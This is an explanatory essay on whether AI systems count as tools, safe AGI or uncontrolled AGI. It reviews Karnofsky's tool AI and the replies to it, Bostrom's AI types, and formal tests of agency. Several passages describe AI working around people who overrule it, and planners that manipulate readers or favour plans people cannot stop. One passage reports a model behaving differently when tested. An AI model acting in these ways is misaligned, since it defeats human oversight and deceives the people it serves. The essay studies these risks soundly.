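# Tool AI, safe AGI and uncontrolled AGI: what the categories mean and what each implies for control

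## The three categories and the two questions behind them

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems, real and imagined, into three groups. Tool AI serves people's purposes under their direction. The other two groups are kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Safe AGI is AGI whose risk of serious harm has been shown to be acceptably low. Uncontrolled AGI is AGI that people do not control, either because nobody has yet shown how to, because controlling it is impossible, or because people had control and lost it.

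"Tool AI" has two meanings. According to the tool AI entry on LessWrong, an online forum that discusses AI risk, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term and used Google Maps as an example. The program works out a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. For Karnofsky, a tool advises and leaves the acting to people (advice-only tool AI). The physicist Max Tegmark, in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, uses the term for any AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals (controllable tool AI). Google Maps fits both meanings, but a self-driving car can fit only Tegmark's, because it steers itself.

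Anthony Aguirre describes a hypothetical AGI at a major research hospital in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*. It analyses all the incoming patient data, keeps up with every new medical paper, designs treatment plans, manages clinical trials and sets the staff rota, and it matches or beats the hospital's top specialists at each task. If the doctors can see what the system is doing, overrule it and switch it off, and the hospital has good evidence that they will still be able to next year, it would be a safe AGI, or close to one. If the system has learned to work around anyone who tries to overrule it, it is an uncontrolled AGI, even if the patients are doing well for now.

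These labels matter because people want to base decisions on them. Tegmark proposes that countries go full speed ahead with controllable tool AI, so long as each product meets national safety standards, and hold AGI back as regulators do an unapproved drug. Aguirre, in the *Engineering the future* chapter of his essay, would let companies build tools but keep what he calls the Gate closed to full AGI and superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, told a conference in Seoul that he wants as little regulation as possible for narrow tools that do not harm other people, and no superintelligence until someone knows how to control it (Viet Nam News, 2026). Under rules like these, a developer whose product changes category could gain or lose the right to sell it, and perhaps to build it.

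### The vocabulary

Capability is what a system can do and how well it does it. Generality is the range of different tasks it can do well. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or directing its steps. These properties vary separately, as examples in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, show. AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, is extremely capable in one domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower is highly autonomous but has little capability or generality. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be capable and autonomous, but it could only drive. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the risk of losing control of such a car as negligible because of its low generality. It describes systems that score high on all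 three properties as the hardest to align or control.

Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. It does not require consciousness. In Tegmark's example, someone running from a heat-seeking missile does not care whether the missile has goals in any human sense. Agency also differs from autonomy, although definitions often combine the two. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment backed by national governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes working "with little to no human oversight" in its definition of an AI agent. But an assistant that plans a trip and books the hotels still chooses and carries out actions even if it has to ask before every payment, so it is an agent with little autonomy.

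Alignment is how well a system's aims match the aims people want it to have. Control is people's ability to direct, limit, correct and stop a system, even when it would otherwise act differently. If a hospital AGI has always done what the doctors wanted, but they have never wanted anything it would not have done anyway, its record is little evidence that they control it. Either property can exist without the other. A system that aims at short hospital stays at the expense of recovery is badly aligned, but the staff still control it if they notice and can stop it. A system might also treat every patient exactly as the doctors would wish and still ignore the off switch. Tegmark describes alignment as a way to make control unnecessary, because nobody needs to hold back a system whose goals match humanity's interests and keep matching them as it improves itself.

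Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aguirre suggests picturing, as a bare minimum, a large number of AGIs, each well beyond the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating superbly. The definition does not specify whether people control it. Yampolskiy believes they could not, because humans cannot control something far more intelligent than themselves, but this is a prediction that needs its own argument.

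### Two questions, four boxes

"AGI" describes what a system can do. "Safe" and "uncontrolled" describe the system's relationship to people, which can change even if its abilities don't. For example, engineers might find a reliable way to shut down an AGI that nobody could previously stop, or a company might dismiss the staff who were monitoring one.

People use "tool" to answer either question, and sometimes both at once. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two clusters of opinion, which it labels "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Experts in the tool cluster tended to believe that AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can simply turn off an AI that misbehaves. The first belief is about what the system is like, and the second is about what people can do to it. The second does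 not follow from the first, since a program can lack goals and still be hard to stop in time.

With generality on one side and control on the other, the labels fall out as follows.

| | People control it | People do not control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Tool AI (advice-only if it leaves the acting to people, otherwise controllable only) | No label |
| **General** | Safe AGI, if someone has shown the risk to be low; also controllable tool AI | Uncontrolled AGI |

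AGI is the extreme case in the "general" row. A language model that drafts letters and writes code also belongs in that row, even if it falls well short of AGI.

The label "safe AGI" only roughly describes what belongs in its box. Alongside his hospital example, Aguirre describes an organised crime syndicate whose AGI hacks, impersonates, spies on and blackmails thousands of victims at the same time. If that AGI obeys the syndicate, somebody controls it, but nobody else would call it safe. An AGI that was thoroughly aligned but answered to no one could be safe and still belong in the right-hand column. The heading "people control it" also doesn't specify which people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is never simply present or absent. One group may have control where another has lost it, and a group can lose control over something minor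 while keeping it over what it cares about most.

The rows and columns are also not independent. Keep The Future Human describes an obedient autonomous agent as a concept in tension, on the grounds that the more autonomously a system acts, the less predictable it tends to be. If that is right, AGI will tend to end up in the right-hand column unless someone works to keep it out, a tendency the table does not show.

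### Narrow AI out of control

The three categories leave out narrow systems that are not under control, but some real systems fit that description or come close to it. On 1 August 2012, a program that the US trading firm Knight Capital used to route customers' share orders to the market began sending orders that nobody wanted. According to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), Knight had moved a section of code in 2005, which left an unused function of the router defective, and had never removed that function. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, so certain orders triggered the old function and the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In the first 45 minutes of trading, it sent more than 4 million orders in response to 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff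 97 emails that identified an error, but the firm did not act on them.

The router was ordinary software that had learned nothing from data, so it is an analogy for narrow AI rather than strictly an example of it. But the failure was so expensive because the router was fast, it had direct access to the market, and nothing checked the orders going out against the orders coming in. All of this could also be true of a learned system.

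A more recent case involves actual AI but a milder failure. More than 100 driverless taxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. One passenger waited for staff who did not come, pressed the SOS button, was told help was on its way, and got out alone. The cars did not defy an order, and designers often want a faulty car to stop, but for a time the people inside could not direct them.

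The three-way scheme has no word for this because its users mostly worry about something larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Knight's router doesn't fit that definition, because it was narrow and its owners could still shut it down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that an AI might escape control merely by being unpredictable, without pursuing any goal, but doesn't assess such cases. Yampolskiy adds the practical reason that a narrow system usually fails within a limited task.

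That is a fair reason for someone concerned with human extinction to look elsewhere, but a much worse one for a financial regulator. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that humanity can lose varying degrees of control through AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. They reach this conclusion partly by defining control broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose control when an AI disrupts something they depend on, even if the AI doesn't gain control of anything. This makes the conclusion rather easy to reach. But the Knight case counts as a loss of control even under a narrower definition, because for most of an hour the firm failed to limit, correct or stop its own program.

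### When an AGI counts as a tool

The table also has one box with two labels, "safe AGI" and "tool AI". Tegmark writes that AGI does not "currently" meet his definition of tool AI, because nobody knows how to control it. If a company worked out how to control its AGI, that AGI would become a tool and, under his proposal, the company could sell it once it met the safety standards. In *Provably safe systems*, published a year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out a path to "safe controlled AGI", which relied on mathematical proof that a system meets requirements people specify. Such an AGI would be a tool by the definition in *The Hopium Wars*.

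Under the controllable definition, "build tools and pause AGI" means "build what you can show you control". That may be what Tegmark intends, but a reader thinking of Google Maps would not expect "tool" to also cover an AGI that runs a hospital.

The overlap is different if "tool AI" means AI that only gives advice. A hospital AGI that sets the rota itself is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, however firmly the staff control it. A system with the same knowledge that only printed recommendations would be one, and LessWrong's entry notes that people generally use "tool AI" with AGI in mind. Whether the printing system is an AGI depends on whether the term "AGI" includes the ability to act alone. The Singapore Consensus says that AGI implies a high degree of autonomy, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, treats AGI as a replacement for humans rather than a tool.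 Under definitions like these, an AGI that only advises is close to a contradiction.

### Where the scheme comes from

The gap and the overlap are less surprising given that no standard text defines the three categories. The terms come from several authors with different purposes. "Tool AI" comes from Karnofsky, and Tegmark and Aguirre later used it with another meaning. "Safe AGI" comes from work on proof and alignment, and "uncontrolled AGI" from Aguirre's warnings about uncontrollable AGI and from the literature on loss of control. The Millennium Project, a think tank, gave the United Nations a different set of three categories, namely narrow, general and super AI. Yampolskiy similarly lists narrow tools, AGI and superintelligence. Both lists rank systems by capability, so neither distinguishes AGI that people control from AGI that they do not.

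The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, which suggests how unsettled the wider vocabulary is. It separates definitions that help people build AI from those that help them study or regulate it. It mostly leaves aside terms for AI that people might consider desirable, such as "aligned AI" and "provably-safe AI", and notes that many of these imply no particular level of capability. In effect, the review separates the two questions that the three-way scheme mixes.

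A scheme built this way can still be useful. But rules like the ones Tegmark, Aguirre and Yampolskiy propose require someone to identify a system's category before a developer builds or releases it, and that may not be possible.

Developers can test for ability, though imperfectly. Control is harder to establish because the evidence has to cover situations that have not yet arisen, and because some systems now behave differently when tested. The Singapore Consensus recounts that Claude 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator Apollo Research concluded its own evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. Even a system that behaves the same when tested can wrongly appear controlled for years. Knight Capital's router carried its defective function from 2005 until 2012, and an inspector using the table at any point in between would probably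 have put it in the left-hand column.

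## Tool AI as a program that advises but does not act

If it is hard to show that people control a system that acts, one answer is to build systems that advise but don't act. Karnofsky calls such systems "tool AI", a term Tegmark uses in a different sense.

Karnofsky developed the idea while deciding whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) paraphrases his call with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype and supported the Institute, and reproduces the weeks of emails that followed. Karnofsky suggested to Tallinn that anyone who could design a computer to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could also design it to report the results instead of acting on them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) made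 the Institute's neglect of this option one of his three main objections to its work.

### The same calculation with a different last step

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A along with its probable results and other actions that score well.

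One of his emails to Tallinn sketches such a program. One function turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes, U. Another predicts the outcome of any action a from the data, f(a, D). The program runs through the possible actions and keeps the one with the highest score:

A = the action a for which U(f(a, D)) is greatest

The last line of the tool AI program is "report A". To turn the program into an agent, a programmer would change that line to "execute A" and could leave the rest unchanged. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would have to do something that people and computers of the time could not, and this function also worried Tallinn.

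Google Maps, roughly speaking, scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, and a driver who dislikes the top one can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky accepts that one could describe any program's behaviour as maximising something, but in his view no single quantity drives Google Maps as a whole, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver. He makes a similar point about Watson, IBM's quiz program. It ran as an agent when it competed on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but its programmers could just as easily have had it list its best answers with a score beside each.

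### Why the tool is neither a boxed oracle nor a Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute wanted to develop the theory for a "Friendly" AI, an agent whose utility function (the quantity it acts to maximise) matched human wishes well enough that people could safely let it reshape the world. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the case for its friendliness. He admitted he had no tight argument for that figure, but his main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the mistakes.

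The familiar alternative to Tool AI was an oracle in a box, an AI that only answers questions and that people confine in case it turns out to be unfriendly. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* examines this proposal. Karnofsky objected that such an oracle is still an agent with its own aims, so people's safety depends on confining it. He also considered an oracle whose utility function would leave it "wishing" to answer helpfully, but he thought that function would probably be as hard to design as a Friendly one.

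Karnofsky's tool has no overall utility function, so it has no motive that people would need to contain or correct. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception from it. The tool is still an oracle under the broad definition, an AI restricted to answering questions, but Karnofsky's point is that it isn't an agent confined to that role.

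### From existing software to a "default picture"

Karnofsky went further than saying a tool-AGI was possible. He wrote that "it ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". His argument can be laid out as follows:

1. Practically all existing software can run as a tool, and it usually does.
2. Software keeps overtaking people in new domains while still working this way.
3. Intelligence involves considering possible actions and scoring each of them before carrying any of them out.
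4. If programmers can separate the scoring from the carrying out, they can have the program display its results instead of acting on them.
5. Therefore a tool-AGI is possible, and it should be our default picture of how AGI will work.

Premise 1 combines a claim about what software can do with a claim about what it usually does, and the second claim is probably false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, points out in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a computer reallocates memory without asking its owner, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without waiting for approval. People get the wrong impression because they notice only the software that communicates with them. It's more plausible that programmers *could* make most software wait for approval, but this would often defeat the software's purpose. For example, no clerk could have approved Knight Capital's orders as fast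 as its router sent them.

The trend in premise 2 is real, but it's unclear how much we can infer from it about AGI. Yudkowsky argued that nobody gets to AI by making a route planner more and more general. He also complained that every writer on the subject had a favourite comparison, such as the industrial revolution or Moore's law, and that none of these settled how a particular design would behave. Karnofsky reasonably asked why ordinary software would be such a poor guide to AGI.

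But even if all past software had been tools, that would partly reflect what people had chosen to build, and their incentives might change. Tallinn suggested that rival teams would want to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for a human, an argument that the writer Gwern Branwen later developed at length. Karnofsky replied that a programmer greedy enough to release an agent for the sake of power wouldn't bother with the Institute's safety theory either. This may be a good reason not to fund the theory, but it doesn't show that people will build tools rather than agents.

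Karnofsky was not highly confident in premise 3. The premise describes a program that scores a list of options using fixed data, but hard problems often require the solver to find things out along the way. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. The researchers had to do original mathematics, write new code and run it on a cluster. A planner that did better would need similar abilities, and using them looks a lot like acting. Tallinn had already asked what would stop an oracle from causing damage while it worked on a hard question, such as the open problem in computer science of whether P equals NP.

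Karnofsky's answer was to keep the data fixed, or to allow a few pre-approved ways of fetching more. If the program needed anything else, it would display a proposal for getting it. This keeps planning separate from acting, but the program can't run an experiment until someone agrees to it. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) thought an agent would be much more useful for plans that involve research.

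Premise 4 is the soundest, but the substitution it describes also works in reverse. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* observed that replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan" turns a tool into an agent. Tallinn imagined someone attaching a trivial "master program" that repeatedly queried the oracle for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program would probably be easy to add, but he was less worried that anyone would want one. He remarked that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though driverless taxis now carry passengers in Wuhan.

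The premises make a decent case that some kinds of tool-AGI are possible. They don't show that tool-AGI should be the default, because that depends on what developers want as well as what they can build.

### Yudkowsky's planning oracle

Much of Yudkowsky's reply defends the Institute rather than criticising tool AI. He calls Karnofsky's tool a "planning Oracle" and argues that building one safely would take nearly the same team as building a safe agent, because both need a model of the world and a way of locating the user within it. He compares doubting this to supposing that someone who optimises sales for an orange company couldn't do it for a banana company. He also denies that the Institute was negligent in not discussing tools, since John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, hadn't seen them as the obvious solution either. Finally, he argues that comparing the risks of such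 designs is a job for full-time specialists, as pricing interest-rate options is.

All of this could be true even if tools were much safer than agents. His more important argument is about whether a person can make good use of what a planning oracle displays.

People would have to trust a tool if they couldn't check its plans, although the tool was meant to make that trust unnecessary. If someone asked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why they should move a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the program had scored with a formula. Similarly, people reading an oracle's DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer couldn't work out for themselves that the protein would fold as the oracle predicts.

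Requiring plans that people can understand, as a remedy, means the program has to choose between possible explanations. To choose well, it needs to predict what each explanation will lead the reader to believe, and its choice then affects the world through the reader. Yudkowsky simplifies an example from a LessWrong commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program displays a report, labelled 99.999% reliable, that the patient will soon die. The patient then commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

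A programmer could try to prevent this by changing what the program optimises. If it selects explanations for accuracy, it can produce self-fulfilling prophecies, as in the patient's case. If it selects them for how good the eventual outcome is, it can choose a useful falsehood over the truth. Rewarding it for the user's happiness would favour advice that persuades the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky doesn't say that any one of these failures is certain. He thinks "just make suggestions" sounds safe because it is an English phrase, and that the dangers appear when someone tries to turn it into mathematics.

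Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more definite proposal. He described a tool version of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a general agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. It would print and answer by following fixed rules, not by maximizing a utility function. Programmers would keep adjusting the program until its policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more only after many successful rounds.

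A fixed printing rule deals with part of the problem, because a program that doesn't select its messages for their effects has no incentive to manipulate anyone. But the rule doesn't settle what to leave out. Any action has a vast number of consequences, so a readable report must omit nearly all of them. Yudkowsky imagines two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program has no information that music matters, its report could omit the loss. He adds that AIXI might have nothing readable to print, since it can represent the world in any way at all.

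Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't represent roads as people do, yet its engineers built an interface that drivers understand. Yudkowsky countered that the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its designers had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations, but he hadn't checked.

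Some LessWrong readers objected that Yudkowsky had attacked only a small part of what Karnofsky was recommending. Google Maps doesn't do original computer science or write its own code, so an argument about programs that do these things can't show that tools in general are unsafe. The objection is right about tools in general, but it helps Karnofsky less because he was defending a tool-AGI, which would be at the powerful end of the range.

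Many systems are possible between Google Maps and a superhuman planner, though, and some very hard problems have answers that are easy to check. Anyone can confirm a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the cube. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a "Math Oracle" that would take axioms and a statement, output a proof or a disproof, and return to its original state after every problem. Even Yudkowsky's protein is easier to check than it seems, because a laboratory could make it and see how it folds. His argument is much stronger for a plan to reorganise an economy, which nobody can fully test without carrying it out.

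### Asking a tool to "prevent human suffering"

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked what it would be like to read such a planner's output. He assumed a superintelligent AI with no objectives except the ones people gave it. In his example, someone asks it to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would display both and people would choose the second.

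This is the most appealing version of the case for tools, but the real list would be longer. It might start with plans to kill everyone with engineered plagues, then nuclear weapons, then nanobots. Next might come various ways of lobotomising everyone, then mixtures of killing, lobotomy and cure. The good plans might be a long way down, or missing. Armstrong still thought the list would be very worthwhile information. Before anyone got hurt, users would learn that the program had misunderstood them, and they could correct it and try again.

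The plans wouldn't come with such helpful names. An efficient plan would consist of steps like running an algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a particular politician, so people would need a summary to know where it led. The program would then need a standard for good summaries. If the standard were that people in the future would agree the summary was good, a plan to take over the world and rewire people's minds until they agreed would meet it. Armstrong imagines the summary of that plan as "cure all humans and give them each a pony". People also couldn't train the program by picking the best summaries from a list, because they wouldn't know what the underlying plans were. They could use toy problems and spot checks, which he considered better than nothing.

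Armstrong did find one way in which a tool is safer than an agent. Suppose the plan is to kill everyone, one person at a time. An agent could carry it out, but people following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first couple of deaths and stop. However, Armstrong concluded that such a plan should rank low, because a plan that people abandon halfway doesn't achieve its goal. The top-ranked plans would be the ones that people couldn't stop, or wouldn't want to stop until it was too late.

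Whether this follows depends on what the program scores. A comment in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, another LessWrong thread, distinguishes two things the prediction function could be predicting:

- what happens if people carry out action a
- what happens if the program outputs action a

A program that makes the second kind of prediction will rank a plan partly by how people react to reading it, which favors seductive plans. With the first kind, a plan gains nothing from being attractive. "Kill everyone with a plague" could rank first and appear on the screen in those words, and that output would be useful even though it is alarming. Karnofsky's sketch uses the first kind, since it scores the outcomes of actions, not of reports. But a programmer could easily slip from one kind into the other. A realistic forecast of people carrying out a plan would include them losing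 their nerve, so seductive plans would again have an advantage, which is Armstrong's problem.

Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". Several commenters thought he had made his argument too easy by assuming a superintelligence whose reasoning nobody could inspect. He was open about assuming superintelligence, and his conclusion shouldn't be applied to weaker programs whose plans people can follow.

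### Bostrom's oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AI into four types. Katja Grace summarised the first three in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. The hospital examples below are illustrations and do not come from Bostrom.

| Type | What it does | In a hospital |
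|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Tells a doctor which treatment is most likely to work |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for another | Reorganises a ward when told to, then stops |
| Sovereign | Acts autonomously, possibly towards long-range objectives | Runs the hospital |
| Tool | Does its job without any goal-directed behaviour by design | Searches for staff rotas that satisfy a set of rules |

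Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ in how much they do between instructions, whereas tools differ from all three in how they work internally. The categories therefore overlap, and Bostrom allows that an oracle could be either a tool or an agent restricted to answering questions. Karnofsky's tool-AGI behaves as an oracle and works internally as a tool. Its internal workings are harder to guarantee than its behavior, because a programmer can remove a program's ability to send orders without knowing how it arrives at its answers.

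Bostrom warned that a system doesn't need to want anything to produce a harmful plan. To solve a hard problem, it may have to search an enormous number of possible solutions, and it will return whichever scores best by its given standard. If the standard leaves out something people care about, the best-scoring solution may sacrifice it. For example, a hospital might ask for the discharge policy that leads to the fewest readmissions, and the search might return one that makes it very hard for sick patients to come back, because the standard counted readmissions and left out patients' health.

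According to *From Superintelligence*, a set of reader's notes on the book, Bostrom also worried that a powerful tool would need internal search and planning processes, and that these might lead to agent-like behaviour nobody had intended. Its builders would then have an agent without the precautions they would have taken if they had meant to build one. He therefore did not regard a tool as automatically safer than a carefully designed agent.

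He was also cautious about ranking the other types, because each could more or less imitate the others. According to Grace's summary, a genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, since people could ask an oracle for blueprints instead of letting the system act. But an oracle that obeys one person might be worse for everyone else than a sovereign with safeguards against foolish or selfish commands.

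### What people can stop, and what they can't

Taking away a program's power to act works best against plans that people can recognise as bad. The tool's mistakes stay on the screen until someone acts on them, so a person has time to compare the options, ask a colleague or start again. The person can also stop halfway, as in the case of Abdul and Beatrice. These benefits are substantial and don't depend on the program having good aims.

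The protection is much weaker when the advice is misleading in ways the reader can't detect. Grace makes this point about previews, in which a genie describes what it will do before doing it. If the AI's model of what people value is wrong and the AI hasn't detected the error, it won't be able to identify which details to point out. The same is true of a tool's report. A doctor reading the discharge policy might see a forecast of fewer readmissions and a lower bill, with no hint that the patients were still ill.

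Human review also offers no protection if people stop reading the tool's plans. Checking plans takes time, and the better a tool's record, the harder it is to justify the delay. Karnofsky expected some of this and suggested that programmers could gradually skip specific human reviews of proposals to collect data, once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. This is sensible for small, familiar decisions. If people extend it to everything, the program is an agent in practice, even if its last line is still "report A". People can ignore a computer's output even when it isn't superhumanly complex, as Knight Capital's unheeded warning emails show.

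Misuse worried Karnofsky more than the possibility that someone would connect his tool to a program with a pointless goal. He and Tallinn disagreed about a lot, but both thought a "Google Maps AGI" could be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, since it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. Karnofsky expected a greedy owner to ask for superweapons straight away, and thought the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win. A tool that worked perfectly would make this worse, because its plans would succeed. He believed the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people put checks on them, but that condition depends on the user and the people around them, and a programmer can't meet it by deleting the "execute A" step.

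## How to tell an agent from a tool

Karnofsky separated tools from agents by the last line of a program, which is "report A" for a tool and "execute A" for an agent. That line is easy to find in a short handwritten program, but much harder to find in a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training, or in a product that sometimes gives advice and sometimes books hotels. Some researchers have therefore tried to define agents by how they behave. Their work mostly bears on advice-only tool AI, whose opposite is an agent. A controllable tool, in Tegmark's sense, can be an agent, so showing that a system is an agent doesn't settle whether people control it.

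Older definitions of an agent were lists of properties. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a weak and a strong notion of agency, according to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025). A weak agent is autonomous, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to its environment and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A strong agent also has human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings admitted that nobody had found a definition everyone would accept, and it is unclear how anyone would check a program for obligation. Three more recent papers offer tests that someone could run, at least in principle.

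### Does a goal or a mechanism explain the behaviour better?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. Physics is the best way to predict a falling stone, but for an animal it usually works better to assume that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them sensibly. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation:

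1. The observer lists possible mechanisms, such as "turn when there is a wall in front".
2. The observer lists possible goals, and works out how a system pursuing each one would behave if it sometimes made mistakes.
3. The observer calculates how probable the actual behaviour is under each list, as a weighted average over everything on it. Call the results M for mechanisms and G for goals.
4. Starting from even odds, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

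P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + M)

One experiment applied this test to a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was roughly 940 times as probable under the goals as under the mechanisms, so it was almost certainly an agent. When it ran in circles, its path was much more probable under the mechanisms. The test could also identify a clumsy agent. On one run the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, but its path was still more probable under the goals because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

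The verdict depends on what the observer puts on the lists. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. An observer who assumed that goals never change would call the triangle a device, but one who allowed for a change of goal would be nearly certain it was an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective.

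### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this calculation is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but only by accident. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The rock wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

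The rock is a slightly unfair example, since "it stays where it is" is at least as simple an explanation as "it wants to stop the water", and the two would probably be about equally simple. The other objection is stronger. If a system only ever makes one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that adding a goal can't shorten it.

Their example is a mouse that stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it goes left. An experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. Going left now gives a 0.70 chance of getting the cheese and going right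 gives 0.30, so if the mouse starts going left, it has adapted to the change.

The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, because its position no longer matters. If it keeps adjusting, it cares about the position for its own sake. By changing one thing at a time like this, the experimenter can draw a diagram of which variables are decisions and which are goals.

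Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible choice after each change, which requires it to be able to learn about the change. Few real systems choose that well. A system that fails to adapt may have no goal, or it may have a goal but not have noticed the change.

### How much does a goal help to predict behaviour?

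Kenton's test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

MEG = the maximum over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the action the system takes, n is the number of actions it could have taken, and the sum runs over all its decisions. E is the average over what the system actually does. Each m is a model of something that pursues the goal with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The observer tries every level of skill and keeps the model that best predicts the system's actions.

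Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards it 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms:

- the model's average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- for a random guess between two options it is log 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since that is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

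Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal, so the measure gives it a lower score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the score for a perfect policy fell. A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

### A thermostat, a route planner, a chess program and a chatbot

The three papers only briefly discuss the thermostat, a Go program and language models. The rest of this table applies the papers' definitions to new cases.

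| | Goal against mechanism | Adaptation | Goal against chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Close to a tie | Not an agent, unless its designers count as part of it | Top score |
| **Route planner** | Probably an agent | Depends which effect changes | High if drivers follow its routes, zero if nobody does |
| **Chess program** | Agent | Agent if it plans from rules it can look up, usually not if it is a fixed network | High |
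| **Chatbot** | Depends on the goals listed | Unclear | Depends on the outcome measured |

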